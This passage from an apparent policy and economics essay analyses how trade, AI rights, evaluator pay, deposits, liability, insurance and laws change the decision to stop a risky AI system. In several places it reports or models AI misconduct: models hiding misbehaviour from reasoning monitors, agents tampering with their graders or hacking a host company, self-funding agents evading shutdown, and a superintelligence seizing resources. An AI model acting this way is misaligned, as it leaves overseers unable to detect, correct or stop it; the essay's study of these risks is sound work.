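The figure of 1,667 leaves out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein suggest in a footnote that discounting would generally just mean more exchanges are needed, but this is true only if the players are very patient. If each exchange counts for 0.9 times the one before, a gain of 3 per exchange for ever is worth only 30, so no number of exchanges reaches 5,000. To reach it, the discount factor has to exceed 0.9994 per exchange. That is easier to meet if exchanges are frequent, since with one a day it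 amounts to about 0.8 a year. The result therefore depends on how much trade takes place in a year compared with what an attacker could seize, and nobody knows that ratio.

Even when both sides gain more from trade than from war, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack should strike first. If peaceful trade is worth 5,001 in total, the AI should hold back only when it is at least 99.9 per cent sure that humans will too. If trade is worth 10,000, it needs to be only about 17 per cent sure. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while humans could still exploit the AI, because giving up that profit would show that humans were sincere.

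They cite evidence that trade discourages violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade and conflict found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. None of this evidence involves a party that can copy itself or be switched off by its trading partner, so it supports the general claim that trade discourages violence more than it supports applying that claim to AI.

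Humans also need something to sell to AI systems. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that it can be profitable to hire someone who is worse at a job than you are. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in earnings, so she pays an accountant $300 instead. Similarly, an AI that is short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers. But an AI that is short of electricity would be competing with people for it, and would do better to seize the power supply and let them starve.

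### How trade changes the stop decision

Under the worked model's threshold rule, the more humans gain from trade with an AI, the more risk they will accept before shutting it down. Suppose the trade is worth $10 billion a year to humans, and each year counts for 0.9 times the year before. The whole stream, 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, is worth $100 billion. If the AI might do $1,000 billion of harm, people who count all the harm will shut it down once the probability of that harm exceeds 100/1,000, or 10 per cent. If the trade doubles in value, they will accept a risk of up to 20 per cent.

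This is the reassurance the proposals offer the AI. It can also be right for society, because a needless stop would now destroy something worth 200. But the operator in the worked model expected to pay for only 50 of the 1,000. If it received a fifth of the original trade, worth 20, it would keep the system running until the probability of disaster reached 40 per cent. If it received the whole trade, it would not stop even when disaster was certain.

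The game between humans and AI does not distinguish a justified shutdown from an attack. A company that deletes a useful system to make room for a better one counts as "attacking", and so does an engineer who halts a system after signs of sabotage. Salib and Goldstein consider the worry that AI rights would be hard to take back. They reply that if AIs did something very frightening, people would unite against them and the rights would probably not stand in the way. That may be true once the danger is obvious, but while the evidence is mixed, the AI's customers, suppliers and lawyers can all argue that nothing has happened yet.

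At present, whoever owns an AI system may copy, alter or delete it. If the AI owned its weights and the computers it ran on, its developer would need legal grounds to interfere with them, and a court or government, rather than the operator, would have to decide whether to shut it down. This would protect the system much more firmly than a developer's profit motive, but it would also add the time and expense of a legal dispute to every emergency shutdown.

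### When the AI is the stronger party

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks how well the argument holds if the AI does not care about human welfare and may be too strong to punish. In his example, the AI wants zinc to make paperclips and can either buy it from the humans who own it or steal it.

If humans can punish theft, for instance with fines or limits on electricity and computing, the AI buys instead of stealing. But the threat works only if people would lose less by carrying it out than by tolerating the theft. Suppose they would lose 5 from a theft and 2 from cutting off the AI. They would cut it off, and the AI trades honestly because it knows this. If they depend on the AI so heavily that they would lose 10 by cutting it off, they will tolerate the theft, and the AI can work that out. The gains from trade that make people's promise to keep the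 AI running believable can therefore also weaken their threat to stop it.

Once the AI is too strong to punish, Thompson no longer expects ordinary trade in most cases. Instead, the AI chooses between taking everything at once and taking a moderate share every year. Suppose, for illustration, that it can take 100 now and 10 a year afterwards from a ruined population, or 30 every year from a population that still finds it worthwhile to work. At a discount factor of 0.9, the yearly share is worth 300 and taking everything at once is worth 190. If the AI is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.7, the yearly share is worth 100 and taking everything is worth about 123, so it takes everything. The same comparison applies whether rival AIs would take in people who flee or a single AI has everyone trapped. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can survive indefinitely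 through backups.

Some safety researchers want to train AIs to care only about the near future, so that they have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. He warns that this could backfire, because in his model AIs that care only about the near future are the ones that plunder.

Thompson presents these results as optimistic, and they are optimistic compared with extinction. However, a patient AI that takes 30 a year gives people nothing in return, and they cannot switch it off. His reasoning applies to the decision whether to stop the AI only while people can still impose a penalty. They also have to decide during that period how dependent on the AI to become.

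In his bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to deal with people and can seize whatever they have. People can still refuse to produce more than they need for themselves. The AI cannot seize zinc that they have not produced, so if it is patient enough to wait for delivery, it pays in advance.

### Bargains with a system that may be misaligned

Developers currently have more power than their models, and providing rewards in advance could help the models trust their offers. Suppose a developer suspects that a model has hidden aims and offers it computing time for its own purposes if it reveals them. Once the model does so, the developer has the information it wanted and a stronger reason to retrain the model. The model's choice therefore depends on how much it trusts the developer. If concealment gives the model a one-in-ten chance of something worth 100 to it, and the offered reward is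 worth 20, it should accept only if the chance of receiving the reward is above 50 per cent.

Under current law, the model has little reason for such trust. Salib and Goldstein point out that it cannot enforce a contract, that its owner may take anything it earns, and that an owner who agrees to share the proceeds may break the agreement at will. Even without new rights for AIs, a developer could make some promises more believable. It could pay first, since nobody can take back computing time that the model has already used. It could place the payment with a human trustee whom a court would hold to the terms. Or it could divide a large bargain into many small ones, so that the developer would lose the model's future cooperation if it broke a promise.

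A promise never to shut the model down is harder to guarantee, because the developer has to keep it every day and may eventually have a good reason to break it. Company promises to preserve retired models cost less to keep, because storing a model is much cheaper than running it for customers.

The developer also has to be able to verify what the AI provides in a deal. It can test a vaccine design, but it may have no way to check a confession. If a confession earns a reward and nobody can verify it, a harmless model has a reason to invent one, and a dangerous model can admit to something minor and conceal the rest. Deals seem most workable when the AI delivers something people can check, such as the location of a security flaw.

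Sekatskaya wants a bargain to replace control as the basis of the relationship between humans and AI. In her view, threatening to destroy an AI unless it adopts human values can work only if the AI values its own survival and its designers always have more information and power than it does. She thinks they will lose that advantage, and that the AI meanwhile learns from the threat to deceive. She proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" that both sides have rational grounds to keep, but concedes that aligning an AI is far harder without control. An AI that expects to become the stronger party can also accept such a contract sincerely today and still find it unprofitable later, a problem shared by Salib and Goldstein's treaty.

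### Restoring the systems that helped

Deals and rights require a system that can reason about human promises. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a way for people to reward useful systems that works even if the systems understand nothing. It groups AIs into lineages, which are families that share weights and infrastructure. Some instances in a lineage help people and replicate less as a result, while others use all their resources to replicate. Because the instances share so much, one fault can disable many of them at once. If people then preferentially restore those that helped them, the lineages that contain helpful instances recover best.

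Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. In a normal year, self-directed instances double and helpful ones grow by half. One year in five, a fault destroys every instance, and people restore only the helpful ones. A purely self-directed lineage dies out at the first fault, while a purely helpful one grows about 5.1-fold over five years. A lineage that keeps 80 per cent of its instances helpful grows about 5.2-fold, the best possible result. Helpfulness therefore persists because it protects the lineage against faults, but the most successful lineage always includes some self-directed instances.

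The insurance loses its value if people restore the wrong instances. If they mistakenly restore half of the self-directed ones, a purely self-directed lineage grows eightfold in five years and outcompetes every mixture. The result is the same if people make no mistakes but half of the self-directed instances can restore themselves. Lo and Zhao find similar limits in their own, more general model. Selection favours no helpfulness at all when people's accuracy is below a minimum, and even perfect accuracy cannot sustain helpfulness when the degree of self-restoration is above a maximum.

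Keeping AIs dependent on people for restoration is in tension with the case for AI property rights. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI that can buy its own computing time is governable because it has something to lose. But such an AI may also be able to buy its own backups and repairs, and then it would no longer need people to restore it. Lo and Zhao find that when AIs cannot restore themselves, a shrinking human population also weakens the AIs, which under their assumptions prevents AIs from driving humans to extinction. Dependence gives people some protection even when it does not make the AIs helpful enough for the human population to grow.

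People may also stop evaluating the systems and deciding which to restore. Everybody benefits from this work, whoever does it, so each person or company is tempted to leave it to others. As fewer people do it, AIs gain less from being helpful and become less helpful, which gives the remaining evaluators less reason to continue. Lo and Zhao show that even when selection preserves some helpful behaviour, the human population may still decline.

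### Agents that pay for their own hosting

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, could in principle keep itself running without any legal rights. Suppose it earns $3,000 a month by writing software for customers and pays $2,000 to rent the machines it runs on. After a year it has saved $12,000, enough to run for six months without customers. Agents that cover their bills stay online and the rest disappear, whether or not they want to survive. Lo and Zhao similarly expect AIs whose behaviour aids replication to become more common, even if they have no intention to replicate.

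Such an agent may have no operator in the ordinary sense. An AI cannot own property, so some person or company legally holds the account, but that holder may never look at what the agent does as long as the money arrives. The customers and the hosting company also benefit from keeping it running, because they get software and rent. If the agent relies on a model that its developer still controls, the developer can cut it off. If it runs on weights that anyone can download, only its hosts can stop it, and it can move to another host. If twenty hosts each independently have a 90 per cent chance of refusing a dangerous agent, the chance that all twenty refuse is about 12 per cent.

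Each host stands to make only a tiny profit. The agent survives because many people each have a small reason to serve it, and none of them sees enough to judge whether it is dangerous. Contract and property rights would protect the agent further by letting it hold the account itself and sue a host that broke its lease.

### Dependence that makes stopping impractical

A system can also become hard to stop because people have arranged their work around it. Businesses dismiss the staff who used to do the job, and those who remain lose practice. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 argument by Kulveit and co-authors that growing reliance on AI may gradually erode human influence, a process known as gradual disempowerment. This can happen without an attack or any single decision to hand over control.

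Suppose, in the example of trade worth 100, that a shutdown costs society 100 today and 20 per cent more each year as people forget how to manage without the system, while the possible harm stays at 1,000. The risk that people tolerate before shutting the system down rises from 10 per cent to about 25 per cent in five years. After thirteen years, a shutdown costs more than the harm, so people would keep the system running even if they were certain the harm would occur.

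Dependence on an AI system raises society's threshold for shutting it down as well as the operator's, whereas a private bonus for keeping it on raises only the operator's. A government that weighed every cost correctly would therefore reach the same conclusion as the company. The mistake would have been made earlier, when each business that dismissed its staff counted its own savings and ignored the small amount it added to everyone's cost of stopping. Making an AI indispensable does reassure it, but it is a poor way to do so because people cannot withdraw the reassurance if the system turns out to be dangerous.

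### Continued running in return for good conduct

One objection to all these arrangements is that they protect dangerous systems as well as safe ones. An AI can earn money for people whether or not its aims are good, and one that is planning harm has a strong reason to stay profitable until it acts. The usual reply is to let an AI keep running only if it behaves well. An AI with money, contracts and the prospect of continued running can lose them, so the law can set penalties in proportion to the offence.

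Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights they propose. An AI could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve its own capabilities without human oversight. It might have to record how it used its computing power and hand over copies of its weights, and it would have no general right to privacy or to copy itself. They would base penalties on how much a violation helped the AI gain power that nobody could check, because violations would often cause no immediate damage.

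They accept that an AI might still use its earnings to become unbeatable and then attack. They think this rarely counts against granting rights, because without rights a conflict is practically certain anyway, and the worst that rights can do is delay it and make it more damaging. This argument holds only if the prisoner's dilemma correctly describes the starting position. If the AI would otherwise have stayed under control, granting it rights may create the danger.

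A short calculation shows what the conduct condition needs. Let V be the value to the AI of continuing to run, G its gain from some misconduct, d the chance that people detect the misconduct, and w the chance that they then stop the system. The AI behaves well if

d × w × V > G

Suppose a system values continued operation at V = 100, people detect its misconduct with probability d = 0.5, and they then shut it down with probability w = 0.8. The prospect of a shutdown deters any misconduct worth less than 40 to the system. Richer trade strengthens this deterrent by raising V, but it also raises what people lose by a shutdown, so it may lower w. If w falls to 0.2, V has to rise to 400 to keep the deterrent at 40. False alarms also weaken the deterrent, because they reduce how much a system gains by behaving well. If people wrongly accuse well-behaved systems 20 per cent of the time, good behaviour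 lowers the chance of accusation only from 0.5 to 0.2, and with the original V and w the deterrent falls to 24.

Detection is the weakest part of the reply. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment by Baker and co-authors in which developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour and continued it. Lo and Zhao also cite the 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. In Lo and Zhao's model, only moderate penalties produce genuine compliance. Weak penalties do not deter misconduct, and very strong ones make it more profitable to look compliant or escape control.

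Harsher penalties therefore cannot make up for poor detection, and they are useless against the gravest misconduct. An AI that succeeds in ending human control faces no penalty, because nobody is left to impose one. People would have to detect its preparations and stop it while it was still earning them money.

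## Proposals to make stopping cheaper or continuing more costly

An operator becomes readier to stop a system if stopping costs it less or if running on costs it more. In the worked model, it stops once

p > (b − s) / (q × min(H, A))

Here p is the probability of a disaster of size H, b is the cost of stopping, s is any payment for stopping, q is the chance that the operator has to pay for the harm, and A is the most it can pay. Most of the proposals below change at least one of these quantities, and some change who estimates p. The examples keep the earlier invented figures (b = 5, H = 1,000 and A = 100, in billions of dollars, with q = 0.5), which put the threshold for stopping at a p of 0.5 per cent for society and 10 per cent for the operator.

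### Cash pay for risk evaluators

Evaluators who test whether a new model is dangerous commonly hold shares in the company, like other staff. Suppose an evaluator earns $900,000 a year, two-thirds of it in shares, and holds four years' worth of those shares. If a warning leads to a stop and the share price falls by 10 per cent, the evaluator loses $240,000. Paying evaluators entirely in cash would remove this loss, lowering b for the person who raises the alarm but not for the company. For 50 such evaluators, the company would need an extra $30 million in cash a year, about four hours of Anthropic's recent sales, but would issue fewer shares.

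One objection is that a warning is more credible when it costs the evaluator money. The table illustrates this with invented error rates for a system judged, before testing, to have a 4 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

| | Evaluator paid partly in shares | Evaluator paid in cash |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm if the system is dangerous | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of an alarm if it is safe | 2% | 10% |
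| Probability of disaster after an alarm | 56% | 27% |
| Probability of disaster after silence | 1.7% | 0.46% |

An alarm from the evaluator with shares is twice as convincing as one from the evaluator paid in cash. That matters if executives want a probability of 50 per cent before they act, but the operator in the model stops at 10 per cent, so either alarm would be enough. The more important difference is in how much reassurance people can take from silence. When the cash-paid evaluator finds nothing, the probability drops just below society's threshold and the system can run. When the evaluator with shares reports nothing, the probability is still more than three times that threshold, because the evaluator might be staying silent to protect the shares.

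A company can also decide in advance which test results lead to a stop, so that the evaluator only has to report the result, not persuade anyone. Such rules are hard to write before anyone knows what the dangers will look like. Until they exist, an evaluator still has to persuade colleagues, who may be less willing to listen to someone who has no financial stake in the company.

Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares is easy to undermine. They may keep shares from an earlier job at the company or hope for a later one that pays in shares, and managers can reward a convenient finding with a bonus or a promotion. Cash pay can also encourage needless stops, since an evaluator who loses nothing from a false alarm may still be blamed for missing a danger. Paying only for warnings that later prove right would avoid this, but then only people who can live without a salary could take the job.

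In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders draws on three years as a researcher at OpenAI to argue that people without a conflict of interest should take part in any decision that risks disaster. He doesn't think money is the only conflict, because people who have spent years building a system and making it safe also find it hard to think critically about its dangers. Paying evaluators in cash also doesn't change the incentives of whoever makes the final decision. At OpenAI, the chief executive could overrule the advice of the Safety Advisory Group.

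Shares also give a company power over former employees. According to Saunders, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of vested shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. OpenAI could have fired a dissenting member of the Safety Advisory Group and then used the same threat to keep that person quiet. It took steps to undo the agreements only after they became public. A company has much less leverage over wages it has already paid in cash.

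The law can also reduce what an evaluator stands to lose by reporting a danger. *The Law of Stop* explains that California and Connecticut now forbid frontier developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. These laws protect the evaluator's job but not the value of their shares.

### Keeping staff during a pause

A company that pauses training leaves many of its best researchers with little to do, and rivals will want to hire them. If they leave, the company loses its lead, and the dangerous work may continue elsewhere. One proposal is to guarantee pay and vesting for the length of the pause. Others are to assign every employee a second job in advance, usually in safety research, or to offer those without work several years of paid leave.

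These measures lower b, the cost of stopping, and the company pays for them. Suppose departures would add $3 billion to b, raising it to $8 billion and the operator's threshold to 16 per cent. Guaranteeing a year's pay for 1,000 researchers at $900,000 each would cost $0.9 billion. If that kept them all, b would fall to $5.9 billion and the threshold to about 12 per cent. The guarantee would save more than three times what it cost, but the operator's threshold would still be well above society's.

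Continued vesting preserves the number of shares an employee receives but doesn't protect their value. If a pause lowers the share price by 10 per cent while a rival's shares are rising, an employee still gains by moving to the rival. The company could promise to buy back shares at the price before the pause, or pay more of its employees' compensation in cash from the start. A buy-back promise would also reduce everyone's financial reason to oppose a stop, but it would be most expensive when the company had lost its income.

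Companies in California can't use contracts to stop staff from leaving for a competitor, because state law voids such agreements. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes how OpenAI's employees used this freedom in November 2023, when more than 700 of them threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. A board that orders a pause against the wishes of its staff could face the same threat. Money doesn't decide every case, since one Anthropic researcher left before his shares vested, but a company can hardly rely on its staff to act against their financial interests.

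Staff on full pay with no duties may informally advise a rival or start a competing company, and those who enjoy the arrangement may be slow to report that the danger is over. Guaranteeing staff pay for doing safety work, instead of for being on leave, reduces both problems if the company has planned enough useful work.

### Compensation for companies that stop

A payment to the company raises s. The worked model showed how sensitive the result is to errors in a flat payment, and how much a payment that depends on a verdict of danger requires of the assessor. Someone must also fund the payment. The invented cost of 5 equals about 27 days of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so even a month's compensation for a single company would be a large item in most public budgets.

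Rivals could pay instead, because they gain from the stop. Suppose the operator loses 5 by stopping, and 4 of that comes from customers moving to rivals. If the rivals had agreed beforehand to hand back those gains, the operator would lose only 1 and its threshold would fall from 10 to 2 per cent. The rivals would also have less reason to welcome the operator's trouble. Taxpayers would owe nothing, and officials would not have to rely on the operator's own claims to estimate its losses, because the rivals' sales would show much of the business that had moved to them.

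Competitors would dispute how many customers they gained because of the stop, though, and a company with a failing product could announce a danger to recover sales it was losing anyway. Agreements to share revenue and jointly halt production also look like a cartel, so governments would probably have to authorise and supervise them.

Developers that expect compensation for halting a dangerous system stand to lose less by building one. Compensation can therefore make them more willing to stop, but it can also encourage more projects that will need to be stopped. A fund could exclude systems whose developers ignored earlier warnings, but those developers would then receive nothing for stopping.

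### Deposits that a company can lose

A deposit makes it more costly to keep a system running after a required stop. The operator places money in escrow with an independent holder and forfeits the money if it misses the stop, whether or not a disaster follows. Because the holder already has the money, it can collect even from an operator that couldn't pay a court judgment.

The deposit can be far smaller than the harm. Suppose an assessor detects 80 per cent of missed stops. Ignoring liability, an operator with a stopping cost of 5 will comply if its expected loss from continuing, 0.8 times the deposit, exceeds 5, so a deposit of just over 6.25 is enough. If the assessor also wrongly finds a violation in 10 per cent of cases where the system was safe, the deposit causes needless stops only if it exceeds 50. Any deposit between 6.25 and 50 therefore works. The verdict-based payment has the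 same range, but it requires the fund to pay operators that comply rather than taking money from those that do not.

The operator also loses income while its money is tied up. A deposit of 6.25 that earns 5 percentage points less in escrow than elsewhere costs the operator about 0.3 a year. The required deposit grows quickly if the operator cares about its share price. For Anthropic, the deposit would have to exceed $200 billion to outweigh the $160 billion that shareholders would lose if the share price fell by 10 per cent.

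An operator could lose an escrow deposit for failing to make a required stop, even if no accident had occurred. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers a different arrangement, in which AI companies must hold $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident. It supposes that this would not much change how Altman or Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, would act. Because that money would be at risk only after an accident, the thought experiment may not count against deposits.

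Much therefore depends on how the rules define a required stop. If a test result requires the company to stop, the company has a reason to run the test less often, or in a way that makes the model look weaker. A company could also borrow the deposit from a bank, but this may help, because a bank that stood to lose billions would want to inspect the system itself. The assessor should not receive forfeited deposits, because it would then profit from finding violations.

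### Liability, and penalties for near misses

Under liability law, the operator pays for harm after it occurs. Reforms can raise q by making claims easier to win and raise A by requiring insurance. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a regime for frontier AI developers based on the one for nuclear power. Developers would owe damages without proof of fault (strict liability), nobody else would owe any (exclusive liability), and the law would cap the total (limited liability).

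In the model, if strict liability made payment certain, q would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the operator's threshold would fall from 10 to 5 per cent. Exclusive liability also helps victims, because they know whom to sue. But a business that runs the developer's model would owe nothing, so it would lose its own legal reason to stop using it. Trout defends exclusive liability by arguing that operators of AI products can prevent less harm as the models become more autonomous.

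A cap limits how much the developer can owe. Trout suggests that raising it far above roughly $200 billion would reduce companies' activity without making them more careful. But reduced activity is the effect that matters when the decision is whether to keep a system running. An operator that could pay 200 and was certain to owe it would stop at 2.5 per cent. With no cap and the means to pay 1,000, it would stop at 0.5 per cent.

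*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cap on liability for AI companies that a federal body has certified. To be certified, a company would have to document its risks, which could improve everyone's estimate of p. If the company has few assets, the cap costs the public little, because the company could not have paid more anyway. If it has large assets, the cap is a real concession and raises the threshold. A company might also produce impressive documents while avoiding the difficult questions. The paper cites research finding that Japan's nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

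Liability for near misses would charge operators while they can still pay. Trout's proposal covers events that "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses as well as those that did. Gabriel Weil, a law professor whom Trout cites, has proposed punitive damages (damages beyond the actual loss) for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of harm too large to compensate.

Suppose there are ten near misses for every disaster and the operator pays damages of 100 for each near miss. It then expects to pay 10p × 100, or 1,000p, for near misses, which equals the whole expected harm. Together with the 50p it already expects to pay for the disaster itself, this lowers its threshold to about 0.48 per cent, almost the same as society's. Courts would need a good estimate of the ratio. If they assumed ten near misses per disaster when there were a hundred, the operator would pay ten times too much and stop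 far too early.

The damages also give operators a reason to hide near misses. The threshold rises to about 0.9 per cent if half of near misses go undetected, and to 3.3 per cent if nine in ten do. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was among the companies that OpenAI's agents hacked in the summer of 2026. *The Law of Stop* recounts that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI was the party best able to identify itself as the source, and heavy damages would discourage a company in that position from looking.

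Saunders expects the first AI catastrophe to come from someone who miscalculated the risk or did not believe in it, rather than from someone who calculated the risk and ignored it because nobody would hold them liable. If the true probability of catastrophe is 5 per cent but the operator believes it is 0.3 per cent, the operator keeps the system running even under full liability.

### How nuclear accident insurance works

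Compulsory insurance partly answers Saunders's objection, because the insurer makes its own estimate of the risk and charges for it in advance. Trout thinks this is especially useful where the most successful developers are likely to be those who most underestimate the danger. He models his proposal on the American nuclear industry, where the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs insurance.

The Price-Anderson Act provides two layers of funding for damage from nuclear accidents. The operator of a large nuclear plant must first buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of every reactor in the scheme contribute. Each owes up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $166 million with a 5 per cent surcharge, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With some 95 reactors in the scheme, the two layers total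 a little over $16 billion. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set these amounts in 2023 and 2024 and adjusts the contributions for inflation every five years. Operators owe nothing above the total, and Congress would have to decide whether to provide more.

The scheme secures money for victims, but it imposes only a modest penalty on the operator that causes the accident. If that operator owns one reactor and the damage uses up both layers, it pays $166 million of some $16 billion, or about 1 per cent, the same as the owner of any other reactor. It also loses its plant, which probably worries it more. As Kierans and colleagues point out, capping liability does not limit the harm an accident can do.

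The second layer does give operators a reason to watch one another. The industry inspects itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and the utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to the institute. Trout describes a case in which a utility's two top executives ignored the institute's warnings. The institute then took the unusual step of sharing those warnings with the utility's board and the government regulator, which led to the executives' dismissal.

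Private insurers inspect the plants too. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on the compulsory liability cover, employs nuclear engineers and visits plants regularly, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. During inspections the engineers determine an Engineering Rating Factor, which feeds into the plant's premium, so a plant that they judge to be riskier pays more. The insurer also sends its findings and recommendations to the operator. (Rewards for a high capacity factor, which a later section covers, can pull the other way.)

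Insurance belongs in the formula's A only if the premium rises with the danger. With a flat premium, the operator pays the same whether it stops the system or keeps it running, and the insurer bears the insured part of the loss, so a harm below the policy limit would cost the operator nothing extra. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes the same criticism of the American oil spill fund, which collects a fixed tax per barrel however careful the oil company is.

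### Carrying the nuclear model over to AI

Available insurance coverage is small compared with the largest possible harms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* estimates that one company can buy at most $20 billion. Even if premiums tracked the danger perfectly, adding 20 to the model operator's assets of 100 would lower the threshold at which it stops only from 10 to 8.3 per cent. Insurance lowers a small company's threshold more. With assets of 5 and a stopping cost of 0.5, the company stops at 20 per cent without insurance and at 4 per cent with it.

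The article, which Trout also wrote, accordingly concludes that a lack of assets is not the main problem that insurance would solve for AI. It expects more benefit from correcting overconfidence and the effects of racing for market share, and from paying for safety research that no single company wants to fund alone. In 2025, it still counted Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, among the companies that a liability of $20 billion might plausibly bankrupt. Anthropic's value has since grown more than 25-fold, which strengthens the conclusion for the largest developers. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although it did not fund this research.)

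Insurance premiums are unlikely to make a large company stop. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes compulsory policies of $2 billion or more for the few leading developers. At a 10 per cent premium, which the paper calls exorbitant, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, or roughly one day of Anthropic's sales. Even if disaster were certain, a fair premium on that policy would not exceed $2 billion, which is less than the $5 billion cost of stopping in the model.

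Refusing cover would be much more powerful. If a developer may not operate without insurance, an insurer can force a stop by withdrawing its policy. But the insurer doesn't bear the whole harm either. Suppose it has collected a premium of 0.2 for a policy that pays 2, and expects to have to pay after half of all disasters. Withdrawing the policy and refunding the premium saves it money only if the probability of disaster exceeds 20 per cent, twice the operator's own threshold. An insurer that feared for its survival would withdraw sooner. Otherwise, it would contribute mainly through the conditions it set beforehand, such as inspections, safety measures and limits on what the system may do.

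Insurers also lack the data they normally use to set prices, because no AI catastrophe has occurred. They would have to model how one could happen, as nuclear insurers do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that insurers price known dangers fairly well, even if the probabilities are uncertain, but suffer ruinous losses from dangers they haven't considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long Covid lockdowns. It therefore suggests requiring insurers of AI to search systematically for new threats.

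Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers could tell a careful AI company from a careless one. They expect premiums to reflect simple facts such as a company's size and the sectors it serves. Trout replies that even a crude premium makes activity more expensive, and that insurers can require particular precautions without pricing them precisely. This reply is more persuasive about how many systems a company runs than about whether it halts one of them, because a premium based on size doesn't rise when a test reveals sabotage.

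If an insurance mandate accepts small policies with many exclusions, insurers will exclude catastrophes. If it lets companies insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, the largest developers will do so, and no outsider will examine them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes forbidding both. It predicts that ordinary insurers will refuse policies much above $500 million, so it recommends that governments encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurance companies cover the risk jointly if developers do not form one.

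A mutual insurer would have access to the developers' own engineers, but it would belong to the companies it was supposed to restrain. Under a negligence rule, usual industry practice largely determines what counts as careful, so a monopoly insurer might even prefer low standards, because higher ones would expose its members to more claims. The article favours strict liability partly for this reason.

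Some harms are too large for any insurer to cover. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, notes that states often act as the insurer of last resort for nuclear accidents, but asks what would justify using public money to insure a private technology that does not clearly provide a public good. When damage crosses borders, it is also unclear which country's law applies and whether victims in poorer countries would receive any compensation.

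A government could charge for such risks without promising full compensation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* mentions government premiums that would in effect tax danger. At a probability of 0.5 per cent, a premium equal to the expected harm would be 5, the same as the model operator's cost of stopping. The operator would then stop at society's threshold, even if it could not pay for the full harm of 1,000. But an error of only 0.1 percentage points in the estimated probability would change the charge by $1 billion, so companies would lobby hard over the estimate.

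### Legal duties to stop

Incentives help only if somebody has the authority and the means to stop a system. Of the 972 unstopped incidents in *The Law of Stop*, 340 involved a stop that was available but went unused. In another 506, stopping was technically possible but nobody had the legal authority to do it or require it, and in the remaining 126 the necessary technology did not exist. Among systems that acted with little supervision, no stop was available in 35 cases, and in 30 of those the technology was missing. The split between legal and technical gaps is uncertain, partly because the coding rules counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps.

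A law can require operators to stop a system instead of leaving them to calculate whether stopping is worthwhile. Seven of the forty laws, standards and company policies that the article surveyed up to early October 2026 contain a binding requirement to stop or to make stopping possible. The table lists the main provisions.

| Law | Who must act | What triggers the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system | A serious incident |
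| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Providers must stop generating and spreading the material; regulators may suspend the service | Illegal content; a refusal to correct it, or serious circumstances |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Providers must limit functions or stop the service | A major security threat |
| South Korea, informatization act | Developers, providers and users must shut down at an agency's request, unless they have good cause not to | Imminent harm to life or body |
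| South Korea, AI act (2026) | Companies must end a violation when the minister orders it | A breach of safety duties |
| EU AI Act | Providers must restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | A demand from the European Commission |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Providers must revoke a licence and the licensee must stop using the system | Removal of the ability to label AI-made content |

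Some developers have a legal duty to stop in certain circumstances. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, comes closest to a general duty, but it applies only after a serious incident and lets the developer repair the system instead of halting it. None of the seven requires a developer to stop because the probability of catastrophe has crossed a stated threshold.

The EU AI Act also requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, and businesses that use them to suspend use when they have reason to think there is a risk. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month. The Commission's power over general-purpose models has applied since August 2026. A provider that disobeys the Commission faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,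 whichever is higher.

A fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover equals about eleven days of average sales, or about 55 days of EU sales for a company that makes a fifth of its sales there. If that company expected a recall to last longer than 55 days and feared no further penalty, it would lose less by paying the fine. A duty to stop depends on the operator's willingness unless the penalty exceeds the cost of stopping or someone else can stop the system.

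The United States has no law that requires a developer to halt a dangerous AI system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to report critical safety incidents, including a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls. Neither law lets the agency that receives the report interrupt the model. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown.

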